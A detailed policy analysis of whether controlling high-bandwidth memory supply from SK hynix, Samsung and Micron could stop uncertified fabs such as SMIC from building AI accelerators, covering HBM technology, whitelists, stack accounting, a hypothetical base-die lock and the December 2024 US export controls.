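# High-bandwidth memory supply as a check on AI accelerators from uncertified fabs

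## AI accelerators, their memory, and fabs outside a mandate

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of several memory dies, each a thin piece of silicon, stacked on top of one another right beside the processor they serve. It delivers data much faster than ordinary memory, and most of the leading chips for training and running AI models depend on it. Only SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make it at a globally competitive scale, and production depends on a handful of facilities in East Asia, as Freed, Pilz and colleagues note in *High Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a primer from the research organisation RAND.

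The short list of suppliers interests people who want to govern AI through its hardware. Some of them have proposed requiring chip factories to build verification or control features into their AI chips. A factory outside such a rule could still make chips without the features, but those chips would need memory. If the memory makers supplied memory only for chips with the features, the factory might have none for its processors.

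### From logic die to accelerator

The word "chip" can mean a single piece of silicon, called a die, or a finished device with several dies inside, as the research institute Epoch AI notes in its 2026 study of the Chinese chip designer Huawei. An AI accelerator is a finished device for training or running AI models, with one or more logic dies and their memory in one package. The logic dies do the arithmetic. Manufacturers cannot print a logic die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers put several side by side to fit more computing power in a package. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two large logic dies to eight HBM stacks.

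A logic die can hold only a small fraction of the data that a large model needs. The rest, mainly the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), is stored in the HBM and must be moved to the logic die whenever a calculation needs it. The rate of this transfer, called memory bandwidth, can limit an accelerator even when its arithmetic is fast. For example, if a model has 60 gigabytes of weights and uses all of them at every step, the accelerator must read all 60 gigabytes to write one token (a word or a piece of one). Nvidia's H100, with five HBM stacks, reads about 3 terabytes per second, so each token takes at least 20 milliseconds and a single user gets at most 50 tokens per second, however fast the logic die is. Operators partly offset this limit by serving many users with each read of the weights, but each user's conversation takes up additional memory and bandwidth.

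In 1994, the computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" for a growing problem: processors were speeding up far faster than the memory that supplied their data, as AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) recounts. The chip company AMD began work in the 2000s on the stacking methods that led to HBM, and SK hynix produced the first HBM chip in 2013. In 2015, an AMD graphics processor mainly for video games became the first product to use HBM, and data-centre chips with HBM followed within a year. HBM now accounts for about half the production cost of an AI chip.

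Ordinary memory connects to the processor through a circuit board, which has room for only a modest number of wires. HBM needs thousands of wires, so an accelerator's logic dies and HBM stacks sit next to each other on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring and no computing circuits. The wires between the dies and the stacks are short and very fine.

Packaging joins the logic dies and HBM stacks into one accelerator. A foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs, prints the logic dies on a silicon wafer. The HBM stacks arrive finished from the memory maker. A packaging plant bonds both to the interposer, mounts the interposer on a substrate that connects it to the rest of the system, and tests the result. The parts must also match in height. According to a Micron white paper on an older generation of HBM, the stack is exactly as tall as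 the processor so that one flat cooler can cover both. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes almost all advanced logic, also dominates this kind of packaging.

Logic and memory chips come from different production lines because they need different manufacturing processes. HBM consists of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as an electric charge on a tiny capacitor. A DRAM plant tunes its process to pack in capacitors that hold their charge, whereas a logic plant aims for fast transistors and many layers of wiring. An accelerator's logic and memory can also come from different companies. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, found Samsung HBM in AMD's MI300X accelerator. A teardown that Epoch AI cites found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and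 SK hynix in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading accelerator of 2025.

Because HBM is manufactured separately from the processor, a government can control the memory without controlling the processor. According to AI Frontiers, this is why US export controls could single out HBM in December 2024. A designer who has logic dies but no HBM stacks cannot finish an accelerator unless the design allows another kind of memory.

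### How makers build an HBM stack

The maker grinds DRAM dies thin, to about 30 micrometres in the taller stacks of recent generations. Vertical electrical connections called through-silicon vias run through each die, and tiny solder bumps join them to the dies above and below. According to Micron, this lets data pass straight down through the silicon instead of travelling around the edges of the chips, as it did in older arrangements. The base die, at the bottom of the stack, handles traffic between the memory dies and the processor. Some engineers also call it a logic die, although it does none of the accelerator's main arithmetic. Memory makers have begun to turn to foundries such as TSMC for the base die, but not for the rest of the stack, so the memory and accelerator supply chains overlap there before the packaging stage.

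Stacking saves space. The speed owes more to width, that is, to the number of connections that carry data at the same time, which SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, describes as HBM's other key feature. The bandwidth of a stack follows from a short formula:

bandwidth (gigabytes per second) = data connections × rate per connection (gigabits per second) ÷ 8

A stack of HBM3 has 1,024 data connections that each carry 6.4 gigabits per second, for a total of 819 gigabytes per second after dividing by eight to convert bits to bytes. A typical memory chip on a graphics card has 32 connections, and each would have to carry about 205 gigabits per second to match that total, far beyond what such chips can do. Because HBM spreads the data over so many connections, it can run each one slowly and use less energy per bit.

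JEDEC, the standards body of the microelectronics industry, sets the specifications. The table gives a top rate for each generation from HBM2 on.

| Generation | Year | Data connections | Rate per connection | Bandwidth per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 2016, revised 2018 | 1,024 | 2.4 Gb/s | 307 GB/s |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 Gb/s | 461 GB/s |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 Gb/s | 819 GB/s |
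| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.6 Gb/s | 1,229 GB/s |
| HBM4 | 2025 | 2,048 | 8.0 Gb/s | 2,048 GB/s |

Bandwidth gains through HBM3E came from faster connections, while HBM4 doubled the number of connections. Under JEDEC's specification, an HBM4 stack has four to sixteen DRAM dies and holds up to 64 gigabytes. Manufacturers can exceed the standard's bandwidth, and Micron reports more than 2.8 terabytes per second for its own HBM4.

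An accelerator's memory bandwidth depends as much on the generation of its stacks as on their number. Eight HBM2 stacks deliver about 2.5 terabytes per second in total, and eight HBM4 stacks deliver more than 16. A designer who can obtain only older stacks has to build a slower accelerator or fit more stacks into the package. The stacks must also be compatible with the memory controller on the logic die. JEDEC eased this constraint for HBM4, the newest generation, by making it compatible with HBM3 controllers.

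Packaging is becoming less of an obstacle. In July 2026, JEDEC published a variant of HBM4 that needs no silicon interposer, and Tom's Hardware's *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs* describes how packagers can attach it to cheap organic substrates instead. The variant has 512 data connections instead of 2,048 and runs each of them four times as fast, so coarser wiring is enough, according to a JEDEC announcement on Business Wire. This change would make scarce packaging capacity somewhat less useful for holding back accelerators, but it would not weaken the leverage of whoever controls the DRAM dies, because the variant uses the same dies as HBM4.

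### What a foundry mandate would ask of a fab

A foundry mandate is a rule that allows fabs (chip factories) to make accelerators only if the chips contain specified verification or control features. Several proposals include the idea in stronger or weaker forms. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists among its options a requirement that new AI chips carry such features, along with inspections to confirm that fabs make only authorised designs. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments could impose monitoring mechanisms on chip manufacturers, but warns that the current mechanisms are prototypes and would need to be made robust enough to withstand attacks by states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes unique chip identities, location checks, limits on networking and remote enforcement among the possible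 features.

The most detailed design comes from Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They would put each AI chip, including its memory, inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". Everything entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which can read the data and sign statements about it with a secret key. An owner could then prove to a regulator that a training run used less than a given amount of computing without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. The processor could also enforce rules, for example by blocking the chip if its owner fails to install an update every three months. If somebody forces the enclosure open, the device erases its keys and can also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues expect that reaching a high standard of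 physical security could take several years.

The companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), describes a scheme in which an international body inspects complying fabs. The body would keep a register of fabs and make random visits to check that no production line is making unregistered AI chips. Where a plant makes the guarantee processors themselves, the equipment might block any other design until a representative of the body authorises it. The body would also thoroughly test perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If a saboteur slipped 1,000 compromised devices into the supply, that sample would contain at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

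A mandate of this kind must define which chips it covers. Aarne and Petrie cite the technical thresholds in US export controls as evidence that lawmakers can do this, and they would probably exempt consumer graphics cards. Accelerators that left the fab before the mandate took effect have no guarantee processor, so governments would have to register them separately and perhaps recall some for refitting.

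Fabs appeal to rule-makers because there are so few of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts fewer than 20 as necessary for AI chip production. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on even greater concentration, since most AI chips are made with one family of TSMC processes that probably only two or three plants can run. A government that persuaded TSMC to cooperate would reach most of the world's accelerators.

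### Fabs that stay outside

An uncertified fab is a logic chip factory that the mandate does not bind or that does not comply with it. Today, such a fab is less likely to be secret than publicly known. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips because the necessary plant is too large and complex to build unseen. A publicly known fab that no participating government controls is the harder case.

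SMIC, China's leading foundry, fits that description. It makes the logic dies for the Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship accelerator of 2026. US export controls keep SMIC from getting the most advanced lithography machines, so its chips are less dense than TSMC's. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC still produces the Ascend dies, using equipment already installed in its plants.

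A mandate can reach a fab through its government or its suppliers. In China's case the first route looks doubtful. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* considers an oversight body of US allies without China more likely than one that includes it, because of general US-China rivalry, Chinese objections to the chip controls, and American fears of espionage. The draft treaty takes the supplier route with countries that do not join, and its parties would refuse them AI chips and the machines for making them. But the United States and its allies already withhold the best machines from SMIC, which still makes logic dies, though they are worse and fewer than it could have made in a free market.

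Chinese membership would not be a permanent solution either. Aarne and Petrie concede that their scheme could not stop a country with its own chip production from making chips without the protections, so they expect governments to renegotiate the thresholds continually. Petrie and colleagues concede that even under their strictest version, in which the chips enforce the rules themselves, a state with fabs could leave gradually by resuming production of unprotected chips.

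### The backstop argument

This gap is why HBM is part of the discussion. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would monitor HBM production as well as logic fabrication, testing and packaging. According to its commentary, large HBM capacity is one feature by which an inspector could recognise an AI chip. An HBM gate goes further than monitoring and is any arrangement under which HBM makers supply memory only for certified accelerators, meaning those with the features the mandate requires. The argument is that an uncertified fab could then make any number of logic dies but still not turn them into enough accelerators to matter. This conclusion rests on five premises.

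1. An accelerator that matters needs HBM. A designer who leaves it out gets a device that moves data too slowly to count in the training or large-scale running of advanced models.

2. Usable quantities of HBM come only from SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. No other maker, in China or anywhere else, can supply enough stacks of a sufficient standard to take their place.

3. Governments can bring those three companies to refuse memory for uncertified chips. The companies, for their part, can tell which chips those are before they ship.

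4. Memory already sold stays where the makers sent it. Buyers do not pile up stacks before the gate closes, pass them on to somebody who packages uncertified logic dies, or strip them out of other devices for reuse.

5. Whatever still gets through is too little to matter. The other four premises may then hold imperfectly, so long as all the accelerators that slip past them add up to less computing power than the foundry mandate exists to prevent.

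## How HBM makers could refuse memory to uncertified chips

The third premise requires that governments can make the HBM makers refuse a sale, and that the makers know which sales to refuse. The small number of makers helps with the first requirement but less with the second, because an HBM stack is largely standardised and can work beside any logic die with a matching memory controller, whoever made the die.

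### Three companies and the governments over them

Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) attributes all HBM revenue to three companies. The shares do not always add up to 100 percent because of rounding.

| Quarter | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 64% | 15% | 21% |
| Q3 2025 | 56% | 23% | 21% |
| Q4 2025 | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| Q1 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
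| Q2 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |

Samsung may already have overtaken SK hynix. The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung's HBM sales in the third quarter of 2026 were $8.7 billion, against $7.6 billion for SK hynix, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, an article on the Korean news site iNews24 (권, 2026). For an HBM gate, which company leads matters less than how concentrated the market is. The two Korean companies together have more than four-fifths of the market, and a gate that omitted either one would leave at least a third of the supply open.

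South Korea has direct authority over most of the world's HBM because Samsung packages its stacks in South Chungcheong and SK hynix produces in North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi. Korean export statistics, which Bernstein used, already break down HBM shipments by province. Micron is an American company and subject to US law, but its main DRAM plants are in Taiwan and Japan, whose governments would also have a say.

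The United States also has leverage over the Korean makers, because its export law can cover goods made abroad with American software or technology, according to AI Frontiers. Washington also decides which American tools the Korean companies may bring into their plants in China. In August 2025 it revoked standing authorisations that had let Samsung and SK hynix bring them in freely, according to *South Korea and the HBM Bottleneck*, an analysis by Li, Anderson and colleagues from a programme for policy scholars. A government that wanted to keep HBM from uncertified chips would therefore have to persuade or compel very few parties, the most important of which is the South Korean government.

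### Refusing a country or a customer

The simplest way to control HBM is to refuse sales to everyone in a given country. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes the US controls of December 2024, which restrict HBM country-wide. The seller has to know where a stack is going, but doesn't need to know anything about the logic die it will sit beside.

Because the rule denies memory by country, it is easy to apply but poorly matched to a foundry mandate. It covers SMIC because SMIC is in China, regardless of its chips' features. A Chinese designer who built in every feature the mandate requires would still get no memory, while an uncertified fab in a country not on the list could keep buying it. The rule can support a foundry mandate only while all uncertified fabs are in denied countries. The match would be fairly good today because SMIC is the main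 example of an uncertified fab.

Destination is also a weak guide to the final user, because customs records don't show whose accelerators the stacks went into. In September 2026, 22 percent of South Korea's HBM exports went to Malaysia, and Bernstein attributes much of this to SK hynix.

A second approach, still only a proposal, is to sell to approved customers alone. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends a whitelist that would restrict HBM sales to approved chip designers. CNAS considers HBM unusually well suited to a whitelist because only a handful of companies need loose stacks: those that design graphics processors, AI accelerators and other high-performance chips. A list that short would be easy to maintain, and an order from an unknown company would stand out.

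CNAS wants the whitelist to keep scarce memory away from competitors of the United States and its allies. To turn it into an HBM gate, governments would have to keep a designer on the list only if its accelerators carry the required verification or control features. Export policy already includes a similar condition. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes a US authorisation available only to buyers who can verify that their chips have not left the intended country. The paper proposes extending such conditions to security features, but not for China or Russia, where the risk of circumvention is too high. An HBM gate that offered China memory in return for compliance would have the same problem, because it would depend on features that a state has ample opportunity to attack.

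A whitelist of designers is also weak because it vets companies, while a foundry mandate applies to chips. An approved designer could order memory for certified logic dies made at TSMC and mount it on dies made at an uncertified fab. To prevent this, governments would have to approve each accelerator design and the packaging plant that receives the stacks.

The US foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 offers a model. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that the rule calls for additional attestations about the performance of logic chips made on processes of 16/14 nanometres and below, and for vetting of chip designers and packaging companies before export. The rule's threshold of around 30 to 40 billion transistors depends partly on whether the finished chip contains HBM, so foundries and packagers already have to find out about the memory.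 To refuse HBM to uncertified chips, memory makers would similarly have to find out about the logic die.

Few packagers would need approval. According to ChinaTalk's *Export Controls and HBM*, nearly all HBM is joined to processors using TSMC's packaging in Taiwan, including for Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon's cloud division. The Malaysian figure is a reason to check whether this is still true.

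HBM makers also know more about their customers than sellers of ordinary DRAM do. In June 2026 the market researcher TrendForce reported that SK hynix had trouble aligning the data signals of its HBM4, which delayed its customer's approval, 권 writes. Makers learn from this kind of testing which accelerator a new stack is for, months before it ships in volume. They probably learn much less from orders for an older generation that needs no new tests, and a front company would find those stacks easiest to buy.

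### Counting stacks from factory to accelerator

A whitelist governs who may receive a stack. To learn what became of it, somebody has to count. The memory maker would report every stack it shipped, the packager would report the accelerator into which each one went, and an inspector would compare the two lists:

missing stacks = stacks shipped − stacks in certified accelerators − stacks in declared stores − stacks destroyed under supervision

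US law already has a limited rule for counting HBM stacks, and several proposals for international agreements would track finished accelerators. A complete count of HBM stacks would combine the two, but it is still only an idea.

A scheme to keep HBM out of uncertified chips would need, among other things, a way to identify each stack, and the HBM standard already provides one. JEDEC's JESD235A revision requires each device to carry a register that records its maker, its place, year and week of manufacture, and a unique serial number. The serial number has 34 bits, enough for about 17 billion stacks. A tester reads the register through a slow serial port meant for testing and repairing the memory. According to Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, this port has been part of HBM from the first version through HBM3. An inspector could identify the stacks inside a finished accelerator without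 opening it, provided the designer had left the port accessible.

The register in JESD235A was not designed to withstand fraud. Its fields have no cryptographic signature, so whoever controls the reading equipment can display any number. A packager could divert a stack to an uncertified accelerator and record it as mounted in a certified one. But the certified accelerator would then be one stack short, which a test of its memory capacity or bandwidth would reveal. Inspectors would have to test a random sample of certified accelerators themselves instead of relying on the packager's readings. They would not need access to the uncertified ones.

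Waste is harder to police. Some stacks fail or break during packaging, and the packager has to write them off. If a plant received a million stacks and reported 3 percent as scrap, but the scrap actually worked, those 30,000 stacks would be enough for 3,750 accelerators with eight stacks each. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* counts broken and surplus AI chips as working ones until the treaty's technical body has certified their destruction, and it bans salvaging parts from them without permission. A stack count would need the same rule for loose memory.

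### A lock in the base die

A technical lock would still work after a stack had reached somebody who meant to misuse it, unlike denial by country, a whitelist or a count. When the accelerator started up, the base die at the bottom of the stack would send the logic die a random number. A certified logic die would sign the number with a secret key and return it, and the base die would unlock the memory only if the signature was valid. A logic die from an uncertified fab would have no key, so it could not use the memory.

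Nobody appears to have published a design for such a lock in HBM. The idea is conceivable mainly because base dies are becoming more capable. *Beyond Host-Side Control* (Yogananda and Li, 2026) compares four arrangements of the memory controller, the circuit that schedules every read and write, ranging from entirely on the processor to entirely on the base die of an HBM4 stack. With a suitably designed link between the two dies, moving the controller to the base die preserved the stack's full bandwidth but added a short delay to each request. Replacing the usual wide connection with such a link also freed 16.85 square millimetres of the processor per stack, so designers have a commercial reason to make this change. The paper does not discuss locks, but a base die that controls memory access in this way could also block it.

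The closest published security design, *SecDDR* (2022), is for ordinary memory modules. In one version, a chip on the module proves its identity to the processor and sets up a secure channel with it, to protect the processor from tampered memory. In an HBM lock, the memory would instead need to verify the processor's identity.

Such a lock would have several weak points. If all certified logic dies shared one key, anyone who extracted it could open every stack. Giving each die its own key solves this only if the base die can receive the list of keys that inspectors have revoked. A builder might also put a certified die in the package to answer the challenge while an uncertified die did the computing, so the lock would have to authenticate later traffic too. Accelerator designers would object to a part that could disable an expensive product by mistake. Stacks already sold would have no lock.

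Time may be the largest obstacle. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 mechanisms by technical readiness and finds that enforcement built into the hardware is among the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms on the AI chip itself would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to be present in enough chips. If a memory lock took as long and work began now, it would be in wide use between 2032 and 2034. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may not stay as concentrated as it is now much beyond then.

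### What proposals for international agreements assume about HBM

The literature on AI agreements treats HBM mainly as a point in the supply chain to monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow. The draft treaty notes that two or three firms supply the HBM market. Neither document appears to propose that memory makers check the logic die's certification before selling HBM.

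Koopmanschap and Barten give HBM makers a more definite role in a regime that would track every new AI chip from fabrication to installation, presume against transfers to anyone outside the regime, and halt production at any fab that inspectors cannot track. They judge this regime technically sufficient today, partly because only three companies make HBM. In the worst case, they write, members could stop all production of new chips because there are so few fabs, packaging plants, HBM producers and suppliers of lithography machines.

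Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody could hide a frontier fab, but that does not help with SMIC, which operates openly. If China stayed outside the agreement, inspectors could not track SMIC's output, and the rule would require a halt that nobody had the authority to order. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility and sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty questions, which decide the outcome in this case.

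In Koopmanschap and Barten's regime, production is easy to monitor because there are only three HBM makers. SMIC operates openly, so monitoring adds little to what governments already know about it, and the three companies are useful mainly because they can withhold memory. SMIC's openness makes this slightly easier, since its main customers are publicly known and a memory maker can refuse them by name. Those customers would then have to buy through intermediaries.

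The draft treaty avoids the difficulty by assuming that the United States and China lead the coalition together. SMIC would then be inside the coalition and subject to inspection, and it could become an uncertified fab only if it cheated or China withdrew.

### Whether makers and governments would refuse

In 2026 a memory maker gives up very little by turning a buyer away, because buyers now compete to secure supply more than they haggle over price. CNAS reports that the prices of some DRAM rose by more than 600 percent in 2025, and that some production capacity is unavailable at any price because it is already committed under long-term contracts. In the third quarter of 2026, world DRAM revenue was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, although shipments, measured in bits, grew only about 4 percent, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Counterpoint's figures.

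Ordinary DRAM is a more attractive product to sell than HBM. HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area per gigabyte, CNAS notes, so a maker that switches to ordinary DRAM loses revenue only if HBM sells for more than three to four times as much per gigabyte. In the second quarter of 2026 HBM prices fell, as ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* reports, while ordinary DRAM prices rose. When its HBM4 ran late, SK hynix already switched some of the capacity to ordinary server and low-power DRAM, according to TrendForce.

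The shortage will end eventually, though perhaps not for several years. Counterpoint expects most of the important new plants to start production only in 2028, and SK hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could continue until 2030. TrendForce forecasts that DRAM contract prices, including HBM, will rise another 15 to 20 percent in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). But the memory business is cyclical. It had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, and repeated gluts bankrupted company after company until three main ones remained. In the next glut, memory makers with idle production lines will have more reason to sell to a large Chinese customer.

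Even in the current shortage, a company with logic dies it cannot use for lack of memory can outbid other buyers, because it would gain more from an extra stack than Nvidia would. Li and colleagues quote a SemiAnalysis estimate that puts Huawei in this position, with its accelerator production limited by memory rather than logic dies. Samsung's sales to China in the last weeks before the US controls took effect suggest that a maker will serve such customers for as long as the law allows. The shortage means that makers would lose little by refusing these customers, but it would still take a legal rule to make them refuse.

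South Korea would have to make that rule itself or at least tolerate an American one. Li and colleagues describe its policy as hedging to avoid a choice between the United States, which it relies on for security, and China, which it trades with for much of its growth. Both Korean makers have plants in China. The US Commerce Department revoked their authorisations in 2025 and said it did not intend to license any expansion or upgrade of those plants, which shows that Washington has leverage. But Li and colleagues warn that sudden demands make Seoul and its companies less willing to cooperate, and that if Korean companies bear most of the cost, political resistance or gradual non-compliance is likely.

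They recommend predictable rules and money. The United States has awarded Samsung up to $6.4 billion for its plants in Texas and SK hynix up to $458 million for an HBM packaging and research plant in Indiana. The Indiana plant would put part of SK hynix's HBM packaging under direct US jurisdiction.

A certification requirement might suit Seoul better than an embargo. It would apply the same test to every buyer, so Korean officials could tell Beijing that Chinese designers could qualify too. Beijing might still see it as an embargo, since the test would require foreign-designed controls in Chinese chips. It could retaliate against Korean plants in China either way.

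The United States might also loosen its own HBM controls. China has reportedly asked it to do so in trade negotiations. In November 2025, as part of such negotiations, the United States suspended for a year a rule extending its blacklist to companies majority-owned by listed firms. A foundry mandate would need HBM controls to last for many years, but governments have so far treated such controls as negotiable.

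### When one company makes both the logic and the memory

A gate works by stopping a sale between two companies, but Samsung could supply HBM for uncertified accelerators without such a sale. It makes HBM and runs logic foundries, and 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*, reports that it produces the base die of its HBM4 on its own 4-nanometre foundry process. If its foundry division accepted an order for uncertified accelerators, its memory division could supply the stacks internally. No whitelist would apply, because there would be no outside customer, and if Samsung also did the packaging in South Korea, no stack would cross a border before it was part of an accelerator.

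The HBM gate would then add nothing to the foundry mandate, because both would depend on the same government's willingness to control the same company. That government would be South Korea's or, for the Texas plants, the US government. The gate would help only if the government enforced it but not the mandate, which is unlikely.

Better accounting could help if a Samsung division were breaking the rules without the government's permission. Inspectors could count stacks as they leave the HBM packaging line in South Chungcheong and treat a transfer to the foundry division as a sale. An illicit foundry order would also put valuable business at risk, since Samsung began commercial shipments of HBM4 to its largest customer in February 2026. The memory shortage weakens this deterrent. A customer such as Nvidia could not easily replace a supplier with a third of the market, so punishing Samsung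 would be expensive. The shortage also means that Samsung would lose little by refusing a buyer.

### When a member leaves with full stores

In the other difficult case, a state stockpiles HBM without cheating. It joins the agreement, certifies its fabs, buys more HBM than it uses for several years, and then withdraws. Its fabs then make logic dies without the required features, and its packagers combine them with the stockpiled memory. The draft treaty's notes include a similar concern about a party that builds up a chip supply chain and then leaves.

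The size of the problem depends on the size of the stores:

accelerators after withdrawal = stacks in store × share of packaged accelerators that work ÷ stacks per accelerator

Suppose the state's packagers normally mount 400,000 stacks a month, each accelerator uses eight, and 70 percent of the accelerators work, which is the yield AI Frontiers assumes for Chinese production. A month's supply in stock would then be enough for 35,000 working uncertified accelerators, and a year's supply for 420,000, even if HBM makers stopped deliveries on the day of withdrawal.

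An HBM gate could limit the damage from a member leaving the treaty by capping how much loose memory, not yet packaged into accelerators, each member may hold. The draft treaty already requires members to register their larger clusters of AI chips, update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Governments could write similar rules for loose memory stacks. They could also require that packaging take place in another member state, so that the memory reaches the buyer only inside a certified accelerator. A departing state would then have to dismantle accelerators to extract the memory. Accepting this packaging rule would be a serious concession for a country with a large chip industry.

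A cap on reserves would also be hard to negotiate now. Supply is short and contracts run for years, so every accelerator designer has a good commercial reason to stockpile memory, and inspectors could not tell a cautious manufacturer from a government preparing to leave the agreement. They would not need to if the memory had a base-die lock that required a fresh licence every few months, because the stockpile would stop working soon after the government withdrew. Nobody has yet designed such a lock, but it is the only form of HBM gate that could disable memory a state already held.

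## The December 2024 export controls on HBM

The United States has written only one form of HBM control into law, which is refusal by country. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, released the rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), on 2 December 2024. Companies had until 31 December to comply with the HBM provisions, which left Chinese buyers four weeks to stock up. The bureau's reasoning is close to the backstop argument. Chinese accelerators rely on imported HBM, so restricting the memory should slow China's efforts to make advanced AI chips at home.

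### How the law defines HBM

US export law gives each class of controlled goods an entry number. Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips, and the December rule added a paragraph c for HBM. The full wording appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Paragraph c covers memory with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre:

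memory bandwidth density = bandwidth (gigabytes per second) ÷ area of the stack or package (square millimetres)

The bureau chose bandwidth density because a limit on bandwidth alone would be easy to evade. If the rule covered only stacks faster than, say, 1,000 gigabytes per second, a maker could sell stacks with half the area and half the bandwidth, and the accelerator's designer would use twice as many. The smaller stacks have the same bandwidth density as the large ones, so the actual rule covers both.

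The areas in the table are approximate because data sheets usually give a stack's bandwidth but not its area. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* also noted that this makes the density hard to calculate. The last column gives the area at which each product's density would fall to exactly 2, and the rule does not cover a product larger than that.

| Memory | Bandwidth | Approximate area | Density (GB/s per mm²) | Area at a density of 2 |
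|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 stack | 307 GB/s | 92 mm² | 3.3 | 154 mm² |
| HBM2E stack | 461 GB/s | 110 mm² | 4.2 | 230 mm² |
| HBM3E stack | 1,229 GB/s | 121 mm² | 10.2 | 614 mm² |
| GDDR7 chip (32 connections at 32 Gb/s) | 128 GB/s | 168 mm² | 0.8 | 64 mm² |
| LPDDR5X package (64 connections at 8.5 Gb/s) | 68 GB/s | 174 mm² | 0.4 | 34 mm² |

The rule covers all three kinds of HBM but not GDDR7, which is used in graphics cards, or LPDDR5X, which is used mainly in phones and laptops. Errors in the area figures would not change this result, because an HBM2E stack would have to be about twice its real size to fall outside the rule, and a GDDR7 chip would have to be less than half its real size to fall within it. The Bureau of Industry and Security likewise found that every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the threshold and that ordinary DRAM did not. The rule therefore does not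 restrict the memory supply of a designer who can manage with GDDR7 or LPDDR5X.

The definition also prevents some relabelling to avoid the controls. It applies whether or not the memory conforms to a JEDEC standard, and it includes memory permanently attached to a die that serves as its control interface, so a maker cannot pass a stack off as a processor because it has a base die. The new HBM4 variant for cheaper substrates would still be far above the threshold.

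One weakness is that the law uses the area of the package when a stack has its own package. A maker could in principle put an HBM2E stack in a package larger than 230 square millimetres and sell it as uncontrolled memory. The buyer would then have to remove the stack undamaged or design an accelerator around an awkwardly large part. An HBM3E package would have to be about 25 millimetres on each side, so few would fit beside a logic die.

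### Memory already joined to a processor

Paragraph c covers loose memory stacks. It stops applying once a packager has joined the stacks to a logic die and the "dominant function" of the resulting product is processing. The bureau considers its controls on finished processors, in paragraphs a and b of the same entry, sufficient for such products.

Those paragraphs rate a chip by its total processing performance, which is its arithmetic rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its rating is about 15,800. Paragraph a covers data-centre chips rated 4,800 or more, and together the two paragraphs also cover many weaker ones, depending on their performance per unit of area. Neither paragraph covers chips rated below 1,600.

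Neither paragraph's criteria include memory, so a device with eight HBM stacks beside a processor rated at 1,500 would fall outside both. Paragraph c might still cover the memory, depending on what counts as the dominant function, which the entry does not define. A company that wanted to get HBM into China and remove it from the device there would have reason to build one.

### Who needs a licence

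Samsung and SK hynix make their HBM in South Korea, so the bureau used a foreign direct product rule to cover goods that never pass through the United States. Under such a rule, US export law applies to a foreign-made good if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. In the part of the December rule on chipmaking tools, the bureau presumes that making any integrated circuit involves at least one such piece of equipment. If that is also true of HBM, the rule covers HBM from all three makers.

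The bureau largely exempts chipmaking tools shipped from allied countries that can impose their own controls, but it sets out no similar exemption for HBM. A Korean company therefore needs a US licence to sell HBM to China even if its own government permits the sale.

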